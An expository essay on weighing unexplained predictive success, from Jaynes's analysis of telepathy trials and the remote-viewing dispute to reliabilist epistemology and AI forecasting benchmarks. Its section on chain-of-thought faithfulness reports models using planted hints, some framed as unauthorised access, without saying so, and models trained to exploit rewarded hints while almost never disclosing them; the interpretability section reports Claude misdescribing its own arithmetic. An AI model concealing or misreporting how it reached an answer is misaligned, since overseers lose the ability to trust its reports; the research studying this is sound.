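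*A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* compares 24 models' forecasts of the next day's earthquakes, using nearly 600 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. The benchmark is an early version of a standard model in which every earthquake can trigger others. This is much harder to beat than a constant base rate, since anyone who knows about aftershocks can beat a constant rate on the day after a large earthquake. A model that predicts factory fires should likewise have to beat a forecaster who knows that a factory with one fire this month is more likely to have another.

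The test took a decade, even in a region with frequent earthquakes and an excellent network of instruments. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) makes the forecasts public, so other researchers can check the scores and compare new models with the old ones. However, they can only backtest new models on those ten years.

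## What repeated unexplained success is evidence for

In the 1950s, telepathy researchers reported results that luck could not plausibly explain, but most scientists still did not believe in telepathy. The physicist E. T. Jaynes defends the scientists' reasoning in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

Gloria Stewart took part in card-guessing trials that Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman reported in 1954. Each guess had a 1 in 5 chance of being right by luck, so 37,100 trials would produce about 7,420 hits on average, with a standard deviation of 77. She had 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above that average. If her true hit rate was the 25.36% she achieved, this result is about 10¹³⁶ times as probable as it would be by luck alone.

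Jaynes points out that if luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, the probability of telepathy would begin with more than 100 nines after the decimal point. But readers of the report can think of other explanations. Somebody may have made mistakes in the records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She may have used a small mirror that nobody noticed, or the experimenters may have invented the data. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", intentional or not, and thinks one could list perhaps a hundred.

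Let T be the probability of telepathy before the trials and D the combined probability of all the deceptions. Jaynes supposes that deception would produce the reported score about as easily as telepathy would. Luck drops out because it makes the score so improbable, and the probability of telepathy after the trials is

T / (T + D)

This formula does not include the number of trials or hits. Jaynes puts T at about 1 in 10 billion. If D is 1 in 1,000, deception is 10 million times as probable as telepathy. The trials leave that ratio unchanged but raise the probability of deception from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1. A higher score would therefore only make a reader like Jaynes more confident of deception. To convince him of telepathy, researchers would have to reduce D below T, and more guesses of the same kind cannot do that.

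Jaynes adds that later evidence supported the suspicion of deception in Soal's experiments. Hyman's *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena* (1995) describes how critics who suspected cheating in another series that Soal ran worked out elaborate schemes that required several people to conspire, including prominent academics and statesmen. The parapsychologist Betty Markwick eventually discovered, partly by luck, that Soal had cheated by a simple method that needed only one person and that none of the critics had thought of.

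### The odds between a leak and an ability

The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts random targets, such as a factory manager's private coin tosses. Suppose that before the test, an assessor puts the probability of a hidden pathway (including cheating and faulty records) at 1 in 100, and the probability of an unknown ability at 1 in a million.

These figures are judgements, but the statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to arrive at them, which Jaynes also uses. The assessor assumes that luck and a perfect ability are the only possible explanations, then estimates how many correct calls in a row would make the two seem equally likely. Someone who says "twenty" is giving the ability a prior probability of about 1 in a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Jaynes's figure for telepathy corresponds to about 33 calls.

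If the pathway and the ability would produce hits at the same rate, the probabilities change as follows during a successful run:

| How many times as probable the hits are as under luck | Luck | Hidden pathway | Unknown ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the test) | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 0.005% |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.01% |
| 1 trillion | practically 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

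The run is some evidence for the ability, raising its probability a hundredfold, from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. The probability cannot rise any further, because the odds favor the pathway over the ability by 10,000 to 1 in every row and would stay the same however many more coin tosses the model predicted correctly.

A clean audit would lower these odds, because auditors are less likely to find nothing when there is a pathway to find. Suppose an audit catches 99% of hidden pathways and never raises a false alarm. The chance of a clean result is then 1% if a pathway exists and 100% if none does. A clean result therefore cuts the odds in favour of a pathway from 10,000 to 1 to about 100 to 1. A second clean audit, equally good and independent of the first, would make the odds about even, and a third, also independent, would make them about 100 to 1 in favour of the ability.

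It is hard to know that an audit is this good. Auditors tested with planted leaks would have to find about 300 out of 300 to rule out, at the usual 5% level, a miss rate above 1 in 100. An even bigger problem is that audits may not be independent. Suppose each audit misses 1% of pathways, and half of those are of a kind no auditor would think of. The second clean audit then reduces the odds only to about 50 to 1, and further audits leave them there. Soal's critics seem to have had a blind spot of this kind, and so did the commission that watched Clever Hans for deliberate signals.

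Auditors with different skills are less likely to overlook the same things. Diaconis (1978), a statistician and former magician, writes that flaws in experiments on extrasensory perception are hard to recognise from published records, but that skilled independent observers who were present often find them. He recommends regularly using magicians and psychologists as observers. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a security specialist who tries to secretly pass an answer to the model during the test.

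### When the targets are real events

Unlike coin tosses, factory fires may be something the model's legitimate data contains information about, so the assessor has to add another explanation, that the model inferred the fires from facts people overlooked. AI systems now do well in forecasting contests, so suppose the assessor gives inference a prior probability of 1 in 5. Inference is then 20 times as probable as a hidden pathway and 200,000 times as probable as an unknown ability. If all three would produce the same hits, a long run of successes doesn't change either ratio.

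Audits for leaks don't help much here, because auditors look for data that should not be there and would rightly pass over the old inspection report and the date for restarting the ovens. Two independent clean audits would make the hidden pathway only as likely as the unknown ability, as they did with the coin tosses, but the odds would still be 200,000 to 1 in favor of inference over the ability.

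The assessors can also ask skilled analysts to look for an inference that leads from the data to the right factory. If analysts would find such an inference half the time when there is one, a failed search only halves the odds that one exists. It would take about 18 independent failed searches to bring those odds down to even, and searches by people with similar training are not independent. Analysts may also succeed less than half the time, since a model can combine thousands of weak clues, as the models that identified City 50337 did.

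Switching to random targets is quicker because they can't be predicted by inference. Without such a test, assessors should assume that a long run of unexplained successes with world events most likely comes from good forecasting. Such forecasting could still be valuable and could use patterns nobody had noticed, but it wouldn't require an unknown way of obtaining information.

### The dispute over remote viewing

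The assessor in these examples knows in advance what an unknown ability would predict. In real disputes, people often disagree about this, and sometimes define the ability only as whatever remains after they exclude every other explanation. Two experts argued over such a definition in 1995, when the American government was deciding what to do with its research on *remote viewing*, the supposed ability to describe places or objects one has not seen.

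The CIA had begun this research in 1972, and other agencies continued it. Most of the experiments took place at SRI International, a research institute in California, and later at the company SAIC. In 1995 the CIA commissioned the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, to evaluate the work. Its panel included Jessica Utts, a statistician who had written favourably about paranormal interpretations, and the psychologist Ray Hyman, a sceptic.

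In a typical later experiment, a random procedure selected a target photograph, and the viewer, who had not seen it, tried to draw or describe it. A judge who did not know which photograph was the target then ranked five photographs, including the target, from best to worst match with the description. By chance, the target's average rank would be 3. The figures in Utts (1995), *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, imply an average of about 2.7 at both SRI and SAIC.

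Utts also cites *ganzfeld* experiments, in which a person in a mildly altered state tries to identify a picture or film clip from four possibilities, usually while someone elsewhere looks at it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Laboratories in Princeton, Amsterdam, Edinburgh and North Carolina reported hit rates between 32% and 37%, with a combined 217 hits in 650 sessions. That total is about 90,000 times as probable if the true hit rate is 33%, the rate that best fits the data, as it is if the rate is 25%.

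Hyman agrees that luck does not explain the results. He also accepts that the SAIC experiments avoided the obvious flaws of earlier work, and admits he cannot say what flaw might remain. The dispute is therefore about what to conclude when luck has been ruled out and nobody can name another explanation.

Utts concludes that researchers have established psychic functioning by the standards of any other science. Her best argument is that the effect appeared in different laboratories using different procedures. A subtle flaw in one procedure would not explain success with another, so a sceptic has to suppose that several flaws, or fraud by many people, produced effects of similar size. Three of SRI's six best viewers also took part at SAIC. Two scored about as well there as the six had at SRI, but the third did much worse.

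She also points to a comparison within one SAIC experiment. Five viewers worked at home and faxed their descriptions to a researcher in Pennsylvania, who posted the correct answers back. The judge worked in California and saw only the descriptions. The viewers succeeded with photographs (p = 0.0073) but not at all with video clips (p = 0.50), although the procedure was almost the same for both. A flaw in the procedure could explain this only if it helped with photographs and not with video clips.

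Hyman reads the same comparison differently. In the Princeton ganzfeld experiments, people succeeded with film clips and not with still pictures. The SAIC researchers suggested that their own results differed because their clips had been too varied, and in a later experiment with a narrower set, viewers succeeded with both kinds of target. Hyman accepts that this may explain the difference, but sees no good reason yet to think that the two laboratories were observing the same thing, since similar average effects can have different causes.

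He objects mainly to defining an effect as psychic when hits exceed chance and every ordinary cause has been excluded, because researchers can't exclude flaws they haven't discovered. Parapsychologists had several times presented experiments as free of flaws and later abandoned them. In one early case, investigators could think of no ordinary explanation until one of the two performers confessed and described the trick. The SAIC experiments also relied on the same judge, the project's principal investigator, and reused viewers and targets, so a hidden flaw could have affected all of them.

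Hyman adds that the definition gives no way to tell when the ability is absent. Some researchers had treated a fall in the hit rate during an experiment as a sign of psychic ability, while others had reported a rise or an unusual number of misses. Finding one of these patterns counted as evidence for the ability, but the absence of that pattern did not count as evidence against it. He wants a positive theory that specifies when the effect should and should not appear.

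In *Response to Ray Hyman's Report* (1995), Utts answers that science often establishes an effect before explaining it. A study of more than 22,000 men showed that aspirin prevents heart attacks, but the same reduction would not have been statistically significant with a tenth as many participants. Nobody can demonstrate the effect in a classroom with a few volunteers. She argues that detecting small psychic effects likewise takes hundreds or thousands of trials.

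Utts is right that an effect does not need a known mechanism. But the researchers in the aspirin study could give the drug to some men and withhold it from others, so they knew that aspirin caused the difference even if they did not know how. In remote viewing, nobody knew how to supply or withhold the psychic ability. Researchers could only block other ways of getting the information and count the hits that remained. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that something raised the hit rate under those conditions than that the cause was a psychic ability.

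Her evidence from several laboratories is stronger than a longer run in one laboratory would be, because flaws can explain it only if every laboratory had one. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 5 chance of an unnoticed flaw large enough to produce the effect. If SRI and SAIC count as one laboratory and the flaws are independent, the chance that all five laboratories have one is 1 in 3,125. Someone who gave psychic ability a prior of 1 in a million should still favour flaws by about 320 to 1, but someone who gave it 1 in 1,000 should favour the ability by about 3 to 1. Fair-minded experts can therefore read the data correctly and still disagree. However, the four ganzfeld laboratories used similar designs, so their flaws might not be independent, which would make the sceptic's case stronger than in this calculation.

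The draft of the American Institutes for Research's *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995) mostly agreed with Hyman on this question. It accepted that there had been more hits than chance would explain but found no clear evidence that the cause was paranormal. It also reported that remote viewing had never guided an intelligence operation, and it recommended that the agencies stop using it.

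Individual successes helped keep interest in the programme alive. UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence* mentions a viewer who drew windmills while the sender was at a California wind farm. Hyman warns that such matches are easy to see once one knows the target. When the psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann tried to repeat the SRI work, viewers were amazed by how well their descriptions fitted the sites. An independent judge found equally striking matches, but paired the descriptions with the wrong sites. Hyman proposes giving evaluators a false target half the time and checking whether they find the true targets more convincing. Assessors could test a chatbot's vague prediction the same way, by mixing real events with invented ones.

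### Hume and Price on testimony

Jaynes's comparison of T with D has the same form as the philosopher David Hume's argument in "Of Miracles" (1748). Hume argued that people should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the report to be false. He thought no testimony had ever met this standard, because uniform experience counts against miracles and people often lie or make mistakes.

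Richard Price, a minister who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes's death, replied in 1767 that ordinary testimony regularly overcomes enormous odds, as when people believe a reported lottery result. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and a newspaper prints the wrong winner 1 time in 100, with every wrong number equally likely. If the newspaper reports that ticket 493,217 won, the odds are 99 to 1 that the report is right, although that ticket had only 1 chance in a million beforehand.

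The newspaper is believable here because a misprint would almost always have produced a different number. But if the editor owned ticket 493,217 and every false report named it, the odds would be about 10,000 to 1 that the ticket had lost, even after the same report. So Price is right that a low prior probability does not by itself make a report unbelievable, and Hume is right that we have to weigh that prior against the probability of a false report. How believable a report is depends on how likely an error would be to produce that particular report.

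Claims of unexplained prediction are usually open to errors that make a failed prediction look successful. A random copying error would rarely turn a wrong date into the right one, but a leak, a biased judge or selective reporting would produce the hits that people report. A timestamped original, such as the Jerusalem Post's article about Grok, rules out only some of these errors.

Price also argued that uniform experience never proves an exception impossible. Imagine someone who starts out treating every failure rate for the tide as equally likely, then sees it come in a million times without fail. They should still give a probability of about 37% that it fails more often than once in a million times. Educated people in the eighteenth century were too confident that stones don't fall from the sky. Jaynes writes that Laplace and others dismissed meteorites as folklore until a fall at Laigle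 in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study.

### From unexplained to positive evidence

"Unexplained" describes only what the assessors know at the time. The orbits of Uranus and Mercury were both once unexplained, and nobody could tell from that alone that one would lead to a new planet and the other to a new theory of gravity. Soal's results were unexplained until Markwick found out how he had cheated.

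Hyman uses Le Verrier's work on Uranus to show what parapsychology lacked. Le Verrier had calculated the size and direction of the planet's deviations from its predicted orbit, so any explanation had to match them. An operator who says only that the model "sometimes knows" about fires gives the assessors nothing comparable to explain. The operator would need to propose how the ability works and use that hypothesis to predict, before the test, where the model should succeed and where it should fail.

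Suppose such a hypothesis predicts a pattern that a hidden pathway would produce only 1 time in 20. If the pattern appears, the odds shift towards the ability by a factor of 20. Three such successes, if independent, give a factor of 8,000, almost enough to cancel odds of 10,000 to 1 against it. But the patterns have to come from the hypothesis, not just from the model's earlier results, because a hidden pathway would probably go on producing the same pattern as before. For example, if a leak from a local fire brigade had always made the model do best with nearby factories, it would probably do the same next year.

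It also helps if doubters can run the test themselves. When Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst announced a way of analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude, they met disbelief at first, as the telepathy researchers had. Jaynes thought this reasonable, since irresponsible claims are more common than improvements of that size. He and Bretthorst gave away their programs so that anyone could try the method on data of their own choosing, and other researchers came to accept it.

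## Whether accuracy is enough without an explanation

If a model kept passing tests that doubters ran themselves, people would still have to decide whether to believe its next answer without knowing how it worked. Philosophers have argued about a human version of this problem since 1980, when Laurence BonJour imagined a perfectly reliable clairvoyant called Norman. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has had no vision and heard no news. BonJour thinks Norman is not justified in believing this.

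In a similar case that Keith Lehrer published in 1990, a surgeon secretly gives Mr Truetemp an implant that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without asking where they come from, and has never checked one against a thermometer. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer argues that he does not know it. The device works by ordinary physics, so the objection does not depend on anything paranormal.

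### Norman and the people who test him

BonJour and Lehrer argued against *process reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), this theory counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Sight and memory pass this test, while guesswork and wishful thinking fail it. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable, so the theory seems to imply that Norman is justified, which many people find hard to accept. To Norman, the belief is no different from a hunch, and BonJour considers it irresponsible to accept a hunch without a reason to trust it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that this argument relies on a very questionable idea of responsibility.

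Reliabilists have several other replies. Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, and judge new cases by comparing them with the lists. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which most people distrust, so they judge Norman unjustified even when told that his power works. This reply fits Truetemp less well, since people generally trust thermometers. Jack Lyons adds the condition that beliefs like Norman's must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as sight did, so a power that Norman acquired suddenly would not justify them.

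A third reply is that Norman's belief starts out justified but loses that justification because of what else he knows or ought to consider. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the other replies fail and defends a version of this one. This reply has the advantage of locating the problem in Norman's evidence, which can change.

Suppose a researcher asks Norman where the President is on 300 randomly chosen mornings, seals his answers and finds them all correct. This would be unlikely if his error rate were above 1%. The researcher now has a good reason to believe Norman's next answer, and Norman will have the same reason once he sees the results. Neither needs to know how he does it. The encyclopedia gives Goldman's example of Henry, who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can conclude that her technique is reliable even if he cannot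 describe it.

The researcher must check the model's answers against an independent source. In Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the gauge as right. After many readings she decides the gauge is reliable, although nothing she did could have shown it was wrong. An operator would make the same mistake by asking a model when a factory will burn and later asking the same model whether it burned.

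For someone who only wants to know where the President is, it makes little difference whether Norman is clairvoyant or picks up police radio without realising it. Jaynes's argument about telepathy suggests that the radio is the more likely explanation. The difference matters if the police encrypt their signals, because beliefs that came from the radio would no longer be reliable, even though Norman would find them as convincing as before.

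### When a track record stops applying

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which take more steps than any person could check. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process. One correct result does not show that a process is reliable, just as one good espresso does not show that a coffee machine is. Unlike Goldman, they also require researchers to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Norman could not give such reasons, but the researcher who tested him could.

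Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, which would apply to a model that predicts factory fires as follows:

| Source | In the fire case |
|---|---|
| Verification (the program computes what its designers intended) and validation (its results match the world) | Testers can compare answers with the fire brigade's log, but nobody specified the calculation that the model should perform |
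| Robustness analysis | Differently built models, given the same files, choose the same factories |
| A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations | Similar forecasting systems have worked in practice, and their developers have learned from the failures |
| Expert knowledge | Fire investigators helped to choose the data and check the results |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak reason by itself, and verification and validation much stronger ones. They also require the checking methods to be reliable, and admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

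People can use a model's track record to judge how accurate it will be in similar conditions, but they have to decide which conditions count as similar. Suppose the fire model is right 90% of the time overall, but 97% of the time for old factories and 60% for new ones. Someone with an old factory should use the 97%, unless the model's accuracy also differs between old factories that make chairs and old factories that make tables. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right category the *generality problem*. It is especially hard to know which differences matter when nobody understands the model.

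Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes earlier research on a model trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The model did very well in tests, but the images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. It had partly learned to tell the collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and it did less well on images from elsewhere.

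A reliabilist can reply that the model was unreliable in the new setting and that testers should have tried it there. Vandenburgh finds this reply inadequate. He argues that even if such a model were usually right in practice, its users would not know that its answers were correct, because it could easily have been wrong if a patient had stood differently. He compares it to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. There is a practical problem whether or not one accepts his definition of knowledge, because a model's past successes may not have involved the change that will cause its next failure.

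Users may also be slow to notice the change. Suppose a model picks the right factory out of two 90% of the time until someone closes a hidden pathway, after which it only guesses. Each later answer provides, on average, about 0.74 bits of evidence that the model is guessing rather than still 90% accurate, so the likelihood ratio reaches 100 to 1 after about nine answers. If the model had been right only 60% of the time before the change, this would take about 226 answers, or four and a half years in a city with fifty factory fires a year. Someone who knew about the pathway could have stopped relying on the model the day the pathway closed.

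In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) accepts that a system may be reliable in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients in the United States with some success, though reports suggest that IBM exaggerated it. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

Durán also argues that accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.954. (The *AUC* is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.) When the researchers retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found a real difference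 between the two sets of photographs. Durán replies that nobody is justified in believing a person is a criminal because of their face, however accurate the network is. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories are not connected to what researchers know about either.

This requirement would exclude the shoulder-space model and probably many other shortcuts. But it would also count against a genuine new ability, which might have no connection with established knowledge at first. The requirement works better as a warning, because people have less idea when a success will end if it doesn't fit with anything else they know.

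Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out that the person using a system also affects how reliable the resulting beliefs are. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer may take this to mean certainty, while a developer would know that it doesn't. They add that most users will have to rely on independent certifiers because they cannot assess the system themselves, and that the necessary accuracy depends on what is at stake. An insurer with thousands of customers could profit from a model that is right 60% of the time, but a manager deciding whether to cancel a fire patrol would need far higher accuracy.

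People sometimes reasonably rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. But the comparison with an AI model has limits. Doctors could see within hours whether aspirin had worked, and human bodies did not change much over those decades, whereas a company can replace a model overnight. The philosopher Duede argues that trust in deep learning cannot be reduced to trust in instruments or trust in experts.

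### Predicting race from X-rays

At least one machine ability was unexplained when researchers found it, held up in further tests and was later partly explained. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *Reading Race* (2021), and in a journal article the following year, that AI models had learned to predict patients' self-reported race from the pixels of medical images alone. Doctors know of no feature in these images that reliably indicates race, and experts cannot easily identify it by looking.

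In the 2022 article, the models had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Some of these tests used data from outside the training sets, so the results are less likely to come from a quirk in one hospital's records.

The researchers then looked for indirect clues. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while patients' diseases and the density of breast tissue in mammograms each reached 0.61. The models still predicted race well after the researchers removed information about bone density. When the researchers filtered out the broad pattern of light and dark, leaving only fine detail, the models could still predict race from images so degraded that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

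Ruling out clues one at a time does not rule out a combination of many weak ones. A clue with an AUC of 0.61 is almost useless alone, but about 35 such clues would together give an AUC of 0.95 if they were independent and their values followed bell curves of equal width.

In 2024 William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* a partial explanation of how AI models identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray. In two well-known collections of chest X-rays, the models' predictions changed with technical settings, including how software adjusted an image's contrast and how much of the body the image showed. These settings differed somewhat between racial groups in the original hospital data. Correcting for some of the differences also reduced a known bias, in which diagnostic models missed disease more often in some groups than in others. Lotter expected many factors to contribute to the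 models' ability to identify race, and did not claim that the settings explain all of it.

The model made each prediction from the image alone, so the information had to come from the image or from what the model had learned about such images. There was no need to suppose that the model got it in some unknown way, even though radiologists had looked at X-rays for more than a century without noticing it.

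Even a partial explanation is useful to someone who wants to rely on the result. If a model depends partly on image settings, its accuracy could fall when a hospital standardises them, even though the patients are the same. Someone who saw only the high AUCs would not have known to check for this.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Part of the X-ray result took years to explain, whereas a language model will offer an explanation immediately. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines *faithfulness* as how closely these steps match the reasoning that actually produces the answer. An unfaithful explanation may still be sensible and lead to the right conclusion.

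Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their test worked as follows:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked again, this time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular option.
3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint, since the hint had probably caused the change.
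4. They checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, Claude acknowledged using it in 41% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 19%.

Given these rates, an explanation that doesn't mention a leak is very weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a model that used a leaked date would mention the leak 25% of the time, and a model without a leak would never mention one. An explanation that doesn't mention a leak is then 75% as likely with a leak as without one. If the odds were 10,000 to 1 in favour of a hidden pathway over an unknown ability, they would fall only to 7,500 to 1. An explanation that does mention a leak would be much stronger evidence, as long as models rarely invent leaks.

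In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following an incorrect hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Training can therefore teach a model to use a shortcut without teaching it to report the shortcut.

Reasoning models still do better than older ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study by James Chua and Owain Evans that found three reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary models. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. The rate in Anthropic's study was 39%, which shows how much the result depends on the test. *Lie to Me* also describes evidence that faithfulness varies with both the task and the model, and that private reasoning may be more faithful than the text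 users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap between reasoning and answers in models whose weights are public.

Planted hints are somewhat artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used ordinary yes-or-no questions and found models giving the same answer to questions that required opposite answers, with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

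The research organisation METR reported more hopeful results in 2025. When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the chain of thought nearly always showed the model using it. This suggests that written reasoning is more useful for detecting long inferences than simple leaks. A model that worked out the date of the fire from dozens of delivery notes might need to write down the steps, while a model that had read "Thursday" in an arsonist's e-mail would not. Even this distinction is unreliable, because the models that identified City 50337 wrote no reasoning.

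### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

Testers can also judge the evidence a forecaster gives, even if that evidence isn't what produced the answer. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backtest for this purpose, with 345 questions whose outcomes are already known. The model can search only articles from before a set date, and it gives a probability and cites its sources. In some versions, it also draws a *causal graph*, a diagram of the events it predicts will lead to the outcome.

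After the outcome, another AI system collects articles and builds a graph of the events that led to it. The testers can then calculate two scores besides accuracy. *Source precision* is the share of the forecaster's cited sources that also appear in the later collection. *Key-event recall* is the share of the later graph's five most important events that also appear in the forecaster's graph, with dates no more than a week apart.

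Six models answered questions from a sample of 120. Chi and colleagues left out any question that opened before a model's knowledge cutoff, which left 525 pairs of models and questions:

| What the model could do | Accuracy | Source precision, right / wrong forecasts | Key-event recall, right / wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – | – |
| Draw a causal graph without searching | 56.6% | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
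| Search earlier articles | 68.8% | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and draw a graph | 64.4% | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |
| The same, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 70.1% / 64.8% | 15.0% / 12.9% |

When the models could not search, their causal graphs for right and wrong answers were almost equally poor. When they could search and also drew a graph, their right forecasts had noticeably better sources than their wrong ones, but many correct answers still had weak support. Drawing a graph did not make the models more accurate. Chi and colleagues suggest that a model may find relevant events and still fail to weigh them well enough to give a good probability.

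Removing questions that a model might remember lowered scores considerably. Answering from memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 69.2% on all 120 questions but 52.7% on those that opened after its cutoff. These percentages imply that 55 questions remained and that the model answered about 83% of the other 65 correctly. Some of those 65 may have been easier, but memory is the obvious explanation for much of the difference.

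In this test, an unexplained prediction would look the same as a lucky guess, a remembered outcome or a good forecast based on different articles, because each would appear as a correct answer with little relevant evidence. The later graphs also contain errors, and when people reviewed 492 events in them, they accepted 68% and rejected 23% for problems such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event. Even a high score does not show that the forecaster used the evidence it cited, since it could have chosen an answer first and looked for support afterwards.

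### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability research* investigates what a model computes without relying on the model's own explanation. Some methods highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, which is how researchers noticed that the space above the shoulders was affecting the COVID-19 model's output. More ambitious methods trace the intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model internally represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a written explanation, because changing the supposed step changed the answer in the predicted way.

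In the same research, the model also gave unfaithful explanations. When the researchers asked it to add 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked how it had done the calculation, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. When they gave it a harder mathematical problem with a suggested answer, they could see it working backwards from that answer to produce steps leading to it.

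In the fire case, investigators with access to the weights could look for an internal representation of the oven restart and change its date. If the model's answer then changed from Thursday to the new date, they would have good evidence that the model had inferred the fire from the schedule. If the answer instead depended on a stored association between the factory and Thursday, they would know to look for a leak in the training data.

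But the tools often fail to produce a clear account. The Anthropic researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and following the steps took hours even for short prompts. They study a simplified replacement for the model, so they can miss part of the real computation. Their method also explains only one answer at a time, and the next correct date might come from a different source. Tracing a stored association does not identify the document it came from either. If the model combined thousands of weak clues, investigators might measure each one's influence and still have no explanation short enough for a person to check.

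## What an unexplained prediction implies for measuring capability

Investigators who cannot explain a correct prediction still have to decide whether it should change their opinion of what the system can do. In reply to a post about Grok's date for the strikes on Iran, Elon Musk wrote, "Prediction of the future is the best measure of intelligence," as quoted in Mint's *Did Grok predict US attack on Iran?* (2026). ABP Live's *Did Grok AI Predict US-Israel Strike Date?* (2026) reports that many people instead believed the chatbot had access to secret military plans. If they had been right, Grok's success would have been evidence of unusual data rather than unusual intelligence.

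### The case for Musk's claim

Prediction has advantages as a measure of capability. Nobody can leak the answer to a question about next month, whereas old exam questions often end up in training data. Testers can also grade a system that knows more than they do, because they can compare its predictions with what happens. Forecasting well requires several abilities at once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) lists extracting relevant evidence, reasoning under uncertainty and assigning calibrated probabilities.

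They also report a rank correlation of 0.68 between models' results on ForecastBench and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other tests. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.) So models with more general ability tend to forecast better.

A forecasting score depends on data, speed and luck as well as reasoning. A printed tide table predicts high water years ahead without any intelligence, and even a brilliant forecaster would do badly on next week's oil price without access to news.

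### What goes into one score

ForecastBench shows how much a model's score can depend on the data it is given. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and competitors see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post without peer review, compares how the benchmark's own baseline models scored on the same questions with and without that price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A program that only repeated the price would have scored 70.9.

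Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 on these questions, and superforecasters scored 75.6. Anyone who copied the price could have gained about 21 of the 26.6 points by which Cassi's system beat a constant forecast of 50%.

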